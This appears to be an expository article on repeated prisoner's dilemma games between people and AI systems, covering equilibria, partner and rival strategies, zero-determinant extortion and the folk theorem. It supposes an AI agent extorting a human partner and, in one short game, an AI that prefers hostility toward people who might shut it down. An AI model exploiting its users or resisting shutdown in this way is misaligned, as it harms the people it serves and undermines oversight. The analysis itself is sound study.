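# Stable relationships in repeated games between humans and AI systems

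## Repeated games between people and AI systems, and what "stable" can mean

A repeated game is a mathematical model in which players face the same choice many times and can react to each other's earlier moves. Economists, biologists and philosophers use such games to study why some pairs settle into cooperation and others into exploitation or open conflict, and how long the arrangement lasts. The players can be people, firms or countries, and increasingly one of them is an AI system. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) lists contract negotiation, procurement and dispute resolution as jobs that people already give to language models. In all three, the same parties tend to meet more than once.

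*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) points out that game theory's existing theorems still hold when AI agents play, but that game theorists mostly had humans in mind, and that the examples behind a theory affect its focus. In a Nash equilibrium, the theory's central idea, neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. When one side is an AI system, it is less obvious what its strategy is, who could change it and how quickly.

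### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose a translator and an AI agent each handle half of a document. Each can check its half carefully (cooperate) or skimp and leave the other to repair the damage (defect). The translator's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
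| --- | --- | --- |
| Translator cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Translator defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The 5 is the temptation payoff (T), the 3 the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the 1 the punishment for mutual defection (P), and the 0 the sucker's payoff (S). A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Taking turns exploiting each other averages 2.5 each per round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

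A payoff is supposed to measure everything a player cares about. Akin (2013), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that guilt over a defection lowers the real value of the temptation payoff, perhaps so far that the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma. The right numbers are harder to find for an AI system, since they could be the points offered in the prompt, the reward signal from training, or the developer's revenue. In Affonso's ten-round games, which had the payoffs above, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, when the other player could no longer retaliate. People in comparable experiments do so 10 to 20% of the time. The points in the prompt may not govern the model's choices, or the model may just not reason backward from the end of the game. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

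A single round is called the stage game. It can be repeated with a fixed chance δ, the continuation probability, that another round follows each one. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), or five when δ = 0.8. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used that value in a laboratory experiment in which 234 people played either OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or another person. δ can equally represent impatience, with each round counting for less than the one before (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

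Cooperation depends on the uncertain ending. If both players know that round ten is the last, each should defect there. Nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, so they should defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With a constant δ, there is no known last round from which to start this argument.

A strategy in the repeated game is a complete rule: a first move, plus a response to every history that could arise. Four simple ones will do most of the work. "Always cooperate" and "always defect" ignore the history. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever. With δ = 0.8, the strategy on the left earns these expected totals against the strategy at the top:

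| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Always defect | 25 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 15 | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| Grim trigger | 15 | 4 | 15 | 15 |

An unconditional defector who meets tit-for-tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. With four later rounds expected, the defector's expected total is 9.

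A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Two unconditional cooperators are not in equilibrium, because either could earn 25 instead of 15 by switching to defection. If both players defect unconditionally, they are in equilibrium but earn only 5 each.

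Two tit-for-tat players also appear to be in equilibrium in the table, but confirming this requires comparing tit-for-tat with every possible strategy, including those the table leaves out. The most dangerous alternative defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even ones, so it collects 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Its expected total is 5/(1 − δ²), or about 13.9, which is less than the 15 from steady cooperation. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as is a pair of grim-trigger players. The folk theorem implies that there are infinitely many more.

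### Who the AI player is

"The AI" in a game like this can be several different things. It may be a fixed program, a learner that updates its rule during play, a language model that adapts only within a conversation, or a line of versions that a developer replaces one after another. They differ from a human opponent, and from each other, roughly as follows:

| Player | Memory | Speed of change | Transparency | Power to commit |
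| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Long, imperfect, lasts from one game to the next | Any round | Others can guess at intentions | Promises and reputation |
| Fixed program | Exactly what the code stores | None until someone rewrites it | Full, if the code is open | Strong, if the other side can check the code |
| Learner | Past payoffs, compressed into learned values | Usually gradual, over many rounds | Low | Weak, since each payoff can shift the rule |
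| Language model in a conversation | The text in front of it, until a reset | Within a few rounds | Low, though it can state a plan | A stated plan, with nothing to enforce it |
| Line of versions | Whatever the developer carries over | Sudden, at each release | Tests of one version may mislead about the next | Rests with the developer |

The fixed program is the oldest of these. All the players in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, which tit-for-tat won, were fixed programs. Their great advantage is that they can commit, because a program does whatever it is coded to do, while a person who says "I will cooperate if you do" may go back on it. People in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) observes that one player's binding commitment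 to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates is enough to secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The other player then gets 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, and can no longer get the temptation payoff.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a game in which each side submits a program that can read the other's source code. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium even in a single round. This equilibrium is fragile, because two such programs that differ by one line will defect against each other. Between a person and an AI system, transparency will mostly run one way, because someone may be able to inspect or simulate the software but nobody can run a copy of the person. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* studies this one-sided access when each simulation reduces the simulating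 player's payoff. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) extends the theory to partial transparency, which seems closer to the access people have to commercial models.

A learner's strategy is harder to specify because at round 500 it depends on the first 499 rounds, so a person who plays against a learner for long enough is, in effect, training it. One common type, the Q-learner, keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation and adjusts it after every payoff. According to Anwar and Georgalos, Kasberger and colleagues found that such algorithms respond to the same incentives as people but cooperate less when cooperation is risky. The algorithms rarely used grim trigger and often sustained cooperation through win-stay-lose-shift, a rule that repeats a move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one.

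Most language models finish learning before the conversation starts. Their weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while they play, but they can react quickly to the record of earlier rounds in the prompt. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports that when opponents switched strategy mid-game, the AI player took 3.7 rounds to adjust and people took 5.4. But only ten people took part, and elsewhere the paper describes the models as slower than people, so this is weak evidence that models adjust faster.

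The memory reset matters more. Anwar and Georgalos wiped GPT-5.2's memory before each new game, and it cooperated in the first round at least nine times in ten. Their participants could not restart a game at will, but users of ordinary chatbots often can. If a tit-for-tat model forgets everything between conversations, a person can defect, start a new conversation and defect again, collecting 5 each time without ever facing retaliation. Against that person, the model is in effect playing "always cooperate", whatever strategy it follows within a conversation.

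Over months or years, a person or firm dealing with an AI system faces successive versions of the model. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Size partly explains the OpenAI decline, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Still, a firm that had built its routines around GPT-4o Mini and then upgraded to GPT-5 Nano would have had a very different partner, despite the similar name. Human partners change too, but they rarely all change on the same day, as every copy of a model can when a firm upgrades.

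### Four questions inside one word

Suppose the translator and the AI agent both play tit-for-tat, with δ = 0.8, and cooperate round after round. Whether their relationship is stable depends on which of four meanings of "stable" we use.

Neither side gains by deviating alone, because the best either can do is 15 and both are already getting it. This is stability in Nash's sense, which takes the other side's strategy as given and assumes that neither side makes mistakes.

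People and software both make mistakes, so it matters whether play returns to its old course after a small disturbance. Tit-for-tat recovers poorly. If the translator skimps once by accident, the agent retaliates in the next round, just as the translator goes back to cooperating. The translator then retaliates in the round after that, and the two keep taking turns defecting, for an average payoff of 2.5 each per round. A further slip can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. If rare errors keep occurring over a very long game, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the average payoff as (R + P + S + T)/4, which is 2.25 here, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins.

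Grim trigger is worse, since one mistaken defection ends cooperation for good. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 behaved much like this. After a partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, the model never cooperated again. Two unconditional defectors, on the other hand, recover perfectly if one cooperates by mistake, since both defect again in the next round.

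A third meaning of "stable" concerns whether a new strategy can spread through a population. If everyone plays tit-for-tat, an unconditional defector can't spread, because it earns 9 while the others earn 15. But an unconditional cooperator also earns 15, so nothing stops the number of cooperators from drifting upward. Once they make up more than 37.5% of the population, a defector earns more than 15 on average and can spread. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes this as an indirect invasion and reports that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game is open to some indirect invasion.

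That result allows newcomers to use any strategy, but models that allow fewer strategies can give a more reassuring answer. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) proves that when every alternative earns strictly less than the established strategy, a small shift in the population dies away exponentially fast. Tit-for-tat does not meet that condition, because "always cooperate" ties with it. Applying these models to AI systems also requires care, because they usually assume that newcomers arrive in small numbers, whereas a developer can replace every copy of an AI system in one release.

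Finally, the payoffs themselves may change, and a relationship that was an equilibrium under the old payoffs may not be one under the new. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 5.5 and nothing else changes, the alternating strategy earns about 15.3 against tit-for-tat, more than the 15 from steady cooperation. The translator and the agent then each have a reason to start cheating every other round. Grim trigger copes worse with accidents than tit-for-tat does, but it copes better with a rising temptation payoff. Had they both been playing grim trigger, a defector would earn only 9.5 after the same change, and neither would gain by defecting unless the temptation payoff exceeded 11.

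Cooperation can also collapse abruptly in larger groups. Conitzer and Oesterheld recount experiments on a model of players linked in a social network, in which the set of players able to sustain cooperation went from everyone to no one as the parameters changed gradually. Mutual defection, by contrast, remains an equilibrium at any temptation payoff and any δ, as long as the payoffs keep the order that makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

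## Types of strategic relationship and how to tell them apart

A translator and an AI agent who both cooperate in every round earn 3 each per round, whether they are playing tit-for-tat or cooperating unconditionally. But in the unconditional case, either could start defecting without penalty. To tell these relationships apart, we need to know what each would do if the other behaved differently, so the table below sorts relationships by strategies as well as payoffs. The payoffs are averages per round with δ = 0.8, or one fifth of the expected totals, and the translator's comes first.

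| Relationship type | Translator's strategy | AI agent's strategy | Average payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partnership | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 3, 3 |
| Rivalry | Tit-for-tat | Defect first, then copy the translator's last move | 2.2, 2.8 |
| Extortion | Always cooperate | Extortion with factor 3 (explained below) | 1.9, 3.7 |
| One-sided exploitation | Always cooperate | Always defect | 0, 5 |
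| Leadership by the agent | Best response to the agent's strategy | Any strategy that the agent will not change | Depend on the agent's strategy |
| Mutual conflict | Always defect | Always defect | 1, 1 |

The types overlap. Leadership depends on who adapts to whom, so a relationship with a leader is also a partnership if the leader plays tit-for-tat, or extortion if the leader plays an extortionate strategy.

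### Partners, rivals and strategies that are both

*Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) defines the two central classes exactly. A player with a partner strategy is never the first to defect, and whatever the co-player does, if the partner's average payoff falls below R, the co-player's does too. If the translator is a partner, the agent can't earn more than 3, and it can earn 3 only if the translator does. Two partners are therefore always in Nash equilibrium. A rival strategy, of which "always defect" is the simplest example, guarantees that its user's average payoff is at least as high as the co-player's, whatever the co-player does.

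Both definitions cover every possible co-player, including ones with unlimited memory, so they look impossible to check. For memory-one strategies, which respond only to the previous round, Hilbe and colleagues prove that two test opponents are enough. A memory-one strategy that never defects first is a partner strategy if both of these opponents earn less than R against it:

- an unconditional defector
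- a player who defects in the first round and after every round of mutual cooperation, and otherwise cooperates.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit-for-tat passes if δ is above 2/3, and grim trigger passes if δ is above 1/2. No memory-one strategy passes if δ is below 1/2.

Q-learning algorithms often sustain cooperation with win-stay-lose-shift, but this rule fails at every δ with these payoffs. An unconditional defector playing against it alternates between earning 5 and 1, averaging 3.2 when δ = 0.8, while the player using the rule averages 0.4. So a learner that has settled on this rule may cooperate well with others that use it and still be easy to exploit.

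A memory-one strategy is a rival strategy if its user never cooperates in the first round or after mutual defection, and if δ(p_CD + p_DC) is at most 1. Here p_CD is the chance that the user cooperates after being exploited, and p_DC is the chance that the user cooperates after exploiting the other side. A rival can forgive or make amends, but can't do both too readily. Tit-for-tat isn't a rival strategy, because it cooperates in the first round, which puts an unconditional defector permanently ahead. It would be a rival strategy if it defected in the first round.

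As long as δ is below 1, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival, because a partner has to cooperate in the first round and a rival has to defect. In a game that never ends, the first round doesn't affect the average payoff, so tit-for-tat is both. Murase and Baek (2020) call such strategies friendly rivals in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*. Mistakes make friendly rivalry difficult, because a player has to forgive an accidental defection and punish a deliberate one without knowing which has just occurred.

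Tit-for-tat fails this test, since one error sets off a long exchange of retaliation. Murase and Baek searched by computer for deterministic strategies that pass it when errors are very rare and the game never ends. They found none with a memory of one round and only 8 among the 65,536 with a memory of two. About 7 trillion strategies with a memory of three rounds pass, but that is only one in 2.6 million.

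One of these, called CAPRI, is simple enough to put into words. Its user cooperates after steady mutual cooperation, accepts punishment for its own mistake, defects once to punish the other side's mistake, takes up an offer to end mutual defection, and defects in all other cases. Suppose the translator and the agent both play CAPRI and the agent skimps by accident. In the next round the translator defects while the agent cooperates, and after that both cooperate again. Over those two rounds, each earns 5 once and 0 once. A person could follow these rules, and so could a language model with the last three rounds in its prompt.

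### How one player can tie the two payoffs together

A partner or rival strategy limits what the two players can earn. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player can impose a much stronger constraint by forcing the two average payoffs onto a straight line the player chooses. They called these zero-determinant strategies because their proof makes a certain determinant equal to zero. Akin presents a simpler proof from Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund.

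Suppose the AI agent plays a memory-one strategy in a very long game. Let v_CC be the share of rounds in which both cooperate, v_CD the share in which only the agent cooperates, v_DC the share in which only the translator cooperates, and v_DD the share in which both defect. Let p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD be the agent's chances of cooperating after each of these outcomes.

The agent can't stop cooperating more often than it starts, give or take one. In the long run, then, its switches in the two directions balance:

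(1 − p_CC)·v_CC + (1 − p_CD)·v_CD = p_DC·v_DC + p_DD·v_DD

This holds whatever the translator does, and it can be rearranged as

(p_CC − 1)·v_CC + (p_CD − 1)·v_CD + p_DC·v_DC + p_DD·v_DD = 0

The agent controls all four multipliers. Suppose it sets each one equal to α times its own payoff in that outcome, plus β times the translator's payoff, plus a constant γ. Weighting payoffs by the share of rounds in which they occur gives average payoffs, so the equation turns into

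α·(agent's average) + β·(translator's average) + γ = 0

The agent has now imposed a linear relation between the two averages. The only constraint is that all four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

An extorter uses this to secure a fixed multiple of the co-player's gain over mutual defection. With a factor of 3, the agent wants its own average minus 1 to be three times the translator's average minus 1. For each outcome, it calculates (own payoff − 1) − 3 × (translator's payoff − 1). It then divides by a number large enough to produce valid probabilities. Press and Dyson's example amounts to dividing by 26:

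| Last round | Agent's payoff | Translator's payoff | Calculation | Multiplier | Agent's chance of cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | −4/26 | 11/13 |
| Only the agent cooperated | 0 | 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | −13/26 | 1/2 |
| Only the translator cooperated | 5 | 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the translator always cooperates, only two outcomes occur. The balance condition gives 4·v_CC = 7·v_DC, so both cooperate in 7 rounds out of 11 and the agent exploits the translator in the other 4. The translator averages 21/11 (about 1.91) per round and the agent 41/11 (about 3.73). Their gains over mutual defection are 0.91 and 2.73, so the agent gains three times as much as the translator.

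Other choices of the constants produce other relationships. A player using a generous strategy bears the larger share of the loss relative to R when the co-player does not cooperate fully. Hilbe and colleagues show that every generous strategy is a partner strategy. A player using an equalizer strategy can set the co-player's average payoff at any value from 1 to 3. For example, an agent that cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the four outcomes, in the order of the table, gives the translator an average of exactly 2 per round, no matter what the translator does. No player can fix their own average in this way.

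### Why the victim's best reply is to cooperate

The translator may feel that the right answer to extortion is to retaliate. In a very long game against the agent in the table, these are the results of four possible replies:

| Translator's reply | Translator's average | Agent's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Cooperate at random half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
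| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

No reply earns the translator more than full cooperation. The balance condition here is 4·v_CC + 13·v_CD = 7·v_DC. Every 7 rounds of mutual cooperation therefore come with 4 rounds in which the agent exploits the translator, and those 11 rounds earn the translator 21 points, or 1.91 per round. Every 7 rounds in which the translator exploits the agent come with 13 in which the agent exploits the translator, and those 20 rounds earn the translator 35 points, or 1.75 per round. Rounds of mutual defection earn 1. Every strategy produces some mixture of these three cases, so none can average more than the 1.91 that full cooperation earns.

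Raising the extortion factor helps the agent only a little. Going from 3 to 5 lifts its best average from 3.73 to 3.94, while the translator's falls to 1.59. The agent can't average more than 4.33 however high the factor, and the translator's incentive to cooperate shrinks towards zero as the factor rises.

This assumes that the extorter will not change strategy. Press and Dyson distinguish between a co-player who only adjusts to earn more and one who realises that the extorter might also adjust. They argue that the second kind of player faces an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. That player may then gain by refusing to cooperate, if this leads the extorter to settle for less. Experiments with extortionate programs give mixed results. Hilbe and colleagues cite one in which generous programs earned more than extortionate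 ones when playing against people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortionate programs earned more in long games in which people knew they faced a computer.

A simple learning algorithm is much closer to the first kind of player. Press and Dyson simulated an extorter with factor 5 against a co-player that took small steps towards a higher payoff. They ran ten versions that differed in how easily the co-player could change each part of its strategy. In all ten, the co-player ended up giving the extorter the maximum. So a person who understands these strategies might be able to extort a learning system, as well as the other way round.

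Extortion can also work in games that are likely to end soon. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2018) derives the conditions. With these payoffs, extortion requires δ above 0.5, and a factor of 3 requires δ of at least 9/13, or about 0.69. With δ = 0.8, the agent could open with a defection, always cooperate after mutual cooperation, cooperate with probability 7/16 after either one-sided outcome, and never cooperate after mutual defection. A translator who always cooperates would again average 1.91 against the agent's 3.73, for expected totals of 9.5 and 18.6. Once this agent has cooperated, it keeps cooperating for as long as the translator does, so someone who saw only the later rounds would think the relationship was a partnership.

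### Sorting by the game or by the exchange

Another approach is to classify the situation the players are in rather than their strategies. *Archetypal games generate diverse models* does this for two-player, two-action games, using David Robinson and David Goforth's map of ordinal games. An ordinal game records only how each player ranks the four outcomes, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. Each player can rank them in 24 ways, which gives 576 combinations, or 144 different games if we ignore the labels on the actions.

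The method can be applied to people deciding whether to run a powerful AI system that may be benign or hostile. Suppose the rankings are as follows, with the people's first:

| | AI is benign | AI is hostile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People run it | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| People shut it down | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |

The AI system does better by being hostile whatever people do, so people shut it down, even though both sides would prefer a benign system that people keep running. If the system's two favourite outcomes swap places, so that it prefers to be benign when people run it, the game has two Nash equilibria: one in which the system is benign and people run it, and the original one in which it is hostile and people shut it down. A small change in the system's preferences can therefore make a good outcome sustainable without guaranteeing it.

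Classifying relationships by the game shows where the temptations and conflicts of interest are, but it can't identify the type of relationship, because many types can occur in the same game. All six types in the table at the start of this section come from the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Favre and Sornette, in *A Generic Model of Dyadic Social Relationships*, sort by what the two sides do for or to each other. Each side can perform action X, perform action Y or do nothing. The authors ask whether the two sides do the same thing, whether either does nothing, and whether they can exchange roles. They prove that the answers yield exactly six categories, however many actions are available, and match them to the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory of social relationships. The examples here are for the translator and the agent:

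| What the two sides do | Example | Fiske's term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same action | Each proofreads the other's half | Equality matching |
| Different actions, exchangeable roles | One drafts and the other edits, and they sometimes swap | Market pricing |
| Different actions, fixed roles | The translator gives instructions and the agent carries them out | Authority ranking |
| One acts at a time, in either direction | Each helps when the other is busy, and nobody keeps count | Communal sharing |
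| Only one ever acts | The agent takes the translator's work and gives nothing back | Asocial |
| Nothing | They never deal with each other | Null |

Unlike the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, this captures the fixed roles of instruction and execution through which many people deal with AI systems. But it ignores how much each action helps or hurts. Fiske's equality matching includes both taking turns at favours and tit-for-tat retaliation, so a partnership and a feud can fall into the same category.

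Favre and Sornette hypothesize that exchanges tend towards equal value because unequal ones put one side at a disadvantage and endanger the relationship. Extortion is a problem for this hypothesis because the victim is at a disadvantage but still has no better reply. The hypothesis is more plausible where people dislike unfairness enough to give up some of their own payoff to end it, or where selection eliminates the disadvantaged side.

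### Reading the type from a record of play

Favre and Sornette also suggest how to find their categories in large records of who did what to whom. The analyst checks whether two people's actions alternate, allowing for some irregularity, and repeats the check over different periods because relationships change. Favre and Sornette warn that analyzing each pair separately can make retaliation between groups look like separate acts of aggression, as when A attacks B and B's friend C then attacks A. Copies of an AI model that share a memory could create the same confusion if one copy responded to what a user had done to another.

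Strategies are harder to identify than actions, because a record shows only what players did in the situations that arose. If the translator and the agent have always cooperated, the record is consistent with almost any strategy that never defects first. The translator can learn more by defecting once and then cooperating again. An unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating, and a tit-for-tat player defects once. Grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift players both keep defecting, but a second defection by the translator brings only the win-stay-lose-shift player back to cooperation.

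If the partner plays grim trigger, the test destroys the partnership it was meant to examine. When the partner is an AI agent, the translator may be able to test a separate copy instead.

Extortion is even harder to confirm. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that the definition requires an exact algebraic relationship between the probabilities of cooperating. Frequencies estimated from a few dozen rounds will almost never satisfy it exactly, even if the player is an extorter. A more practical check is to play several strategies against the suspect for a long time. If the pairs of average payoffs lie close to a straight line through (1, 1), and the suspect's gains above 1 are always about three times the other side's, the suspect is probably extorting with a factor of 3.

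### The same type with and without an equilibrium

Hilbe and colleagues define partner and rival strategies by what they guarantee, not by whether any pair of them is in equilibrium. Relationship types and equilibria are distinct, and neither implies the other.

The same type of relationship can arise from several equilibria. At δ = 0.8, for example, a partnership can consist of two tit-for-tat players, two grim-trigger players or one of each, and all three pairs are Nash equilibria.

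Akin distinguishes further among cooperative equilibria. Against what he calls a good strategy, which is a partner strategy in an endless game, the co-player can earn R only if the user does too. A strategy that is merely "of Nash type" stops the co-player from earning more than R but may not protect its user. Win-stay-lose-shift is an example with these payoffs. In a very long game, two players who use it earn 3 each on average, and neither can gain by switching. If the translator switches to unconditional defection, the translator alternately earns 5 and 1. That still averages 3, so the translator has no selfish reason to stay in the partnership or to leave it, but the agent's average drops to 0.5.

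Two players can also have a type of relationship without being in equilibrium. Two unconditional defectors are in mutual conflict, earn 1 each and are in Nash equilibrium. Two extorters with factor 3 also end up earning 1 each, because each one's gain over mutual defection must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. The record shows unbroken defection in both cases. Yet either extorter could raise its average from 1 to 1.91 by cooperating unconditionally, while an unconditional defector facing another can't gain by changing strategy. Hilbe and colleagues note that extorters can't spread very far in a single population, because they increasingly meet each other and earn little when they do.

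Even when the victim always cooperates, extortion is not a Nash equilibrium. The victim can't do better by switching strategies, but the extorter can earn 5 per round instead of 3.73 by always defecting. The victim would then have reason to defect too. Extortion can last only if something keeps the extorter from changing strategy while the victim adapts. Hilbe and colleagues report that when two separate populations interact, the one that evolves more slowly can end up as the extorter, because its slowness works as a commitment. An AI agent that its developer rarely updates could be in that position, and so could a person of fixed habits who deals with a fast learner.

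## Nash equilibrium and the many relationships it allows

Partners, like an extorter whose victim always cooperates, could earn more in the current round by defecting. The prospect of losing later cooperation can deter partners, and the size of that loss depends on how likely another round is.

### How much future a partnership needs

Suppose the translator and the agent both play grim trigger. If they keep cooperating, each expects 3/(1 − δ) points in total. A player who defects gets 5 in that round and at most 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting doesn't pay if

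3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. For other payoffs the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Tit-for-tat needs a higher δ because its punishment can be much shorter. Its next move depends only on the co-player's last move, so someone who has just defected against it always faces the same choice: cooperate, take 0 and restore cooperation, or defect again and take 1. Whichever is better once is better every time. That leaves only two departures to check, defecting forever and defecting every other round. Defecting forever earns the same as against grim trigger. Defecting every other round earns 5/(1 − δ²), which is no more than 3/(1 − δ) if 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. These are the expected totals:

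| δ | Always cooperate | Defect forever | Defect every other round against tit-for-tat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 13.9 |

At δ = 0.6, then, two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium and two tit-for-tat players are not.

Permanent mutual defection is the harshest punishment available, because either player can always secure 1 per round by defecting. When δ is below 1/2, even that threat can't sustain mutual cooperation. But the players can still take turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates. A player who defects when it is their turn to cooperate gains only 1 and gives up a payoff of 5 in the next round, if there is one. If any departure leads to permanent defection, taking turns is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/4, so a pair whose future is too short for steady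 cooperation may still be able to alternate.

### The folk theorem

Game theorists knew the general result before anyone had published a proof, hence its name. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a strong version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986). For two players, it covers every pair of average payoffs that meets two conditions:

- some mixture of the stage game's outcomes produces it
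- each player gets more than the minmax payoff, the lowest level to which the other side can hold a player who responds as well as possible.

If δ is close enough to 1, every such pair results from some equilibrium. In the running example, the minmax payoff is 1 for both players, and these pairs fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (1, 4.33), (3, 3) and (4.33, 1).

Many of these equilibria exist even when δ is not very close to 1. The table lists four that exist at δ = 0.8, all sustained by the same threat of permanent defection if anyone departs from the pattern.

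| Pattern | Translator's average | Agent's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| They take turns exploiting each other, the agent first | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Both cooperate for two rounds, then the agent exploits the translator for one, and so on | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Both always defect | 1 | 1 |

In the third pattern, the translator knows that every third round will go badly. The translator is most tempted to quit in the round just before a bad one, when defecting would earn an expected total of 9. Staying earns 10.1, so the translator stays. At δ = 0.85, the agent could exploit the translator every second round, and in the long run the translator would average 1.5 per round and the agent 4.

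Even the division of payoffs that an extorter achieves can be an equilibrium. With a factor of 3, that meant exploiting the victim in 4 rounds out of 11 and cooperating in the rest. Suppose the two follow that schedule openly, with the 4 exploitative rounds spread out and permanent defection as the penalty for any departure. At δ = 0.8, neither gains by departing from it. The penalty now applies to the stronger side too, which stops it from taking the payoff of 5 in every round.

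Fair, lopsided and hostile relationships can thus all be Nash equilibria of the same game with the same δ. If we know only that a person and an AI system are in equilibrium, we can conclude little more than that neither averages less than 1. Which equilibrium they reach depends on factors outside the definition, such as their first few moves, what each expects of the other, or a custom both know.

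### Threats that are worth carrying out

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that no one would carry out, as long as the threat deters. Reinhard Selten's stricter concept, subgame perfection, requires the players' strategies to be best responses to each other after every possible history, including those that would never occur if the players followed their strategies.

Two tit-for-tat players fail this test. Suppose that δ = 0.8 and the agent skimps once. If the translator retaliates, as tit-for-tat requires, the two take turns defecting and the translator expects 13.9. If the translator cooperates instead, both return to cooperating and the translator expects 15. The same comparison, made for the agent, set the threshold of 2/3. So whenever δ is above 2/3, the threat of retaliation deters the agent, but the translator does better by not carrying it out.

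Grim trigger needs a small change to be subgame perfect. As defined so far, it reacts only to the other side's defections, so a player who defects by mistake cooperates in the next round while the other side defects. If a player's own defection also triggers permanent defection, both sides defect from the next round on, and neither can gain by cooperating alone. The pair of strategies is then subgame perfect for any δ of at least 1/2.

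Some threats hurt the punisher in every single round. One of the games in Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, has a helper and a recipient, with the helper's payoff first:

| | Recipient works | Recipient shirks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helper helps | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Helper refuses | 1, −2 | −1, −3 |

Helping is better for the helper whatever the recipient does, so the threat "work or I'll stop helping" isn't credible in a single round. It can be credible in a repeated game if the recipient punishes a helper who gives in. Suppose that if the recipient ever shirks, the helper refuses to help from then on while the recipient works, and that if the helper gives in, the recipient shirks forever. Giving in earns the helper 2 once and 0 afterwards, whereas refusing earns 1 in every round, so the helper keeps refusing if the discount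 factor δ is at least 1/2. The recipient knows this and therefore has no reason to shirk.

Subgame perfection still assumes that the players can't talk things over. After a defection, two grim-trigger players face permanent payoffs of 1 each, and both would rather forget the defection and return to 3 each. If they expect to do that, the threat no longer deters anyone. An equilibrium is renegotiation-proof, in the basic sense Joseph Farrell and Maskin defined in 1989, if what it prescribes after one sequence of moves is never worse for both players than what it prescribes after another. Grim trigger fails this test because its punishment phase is worse for both players than its opening phase.

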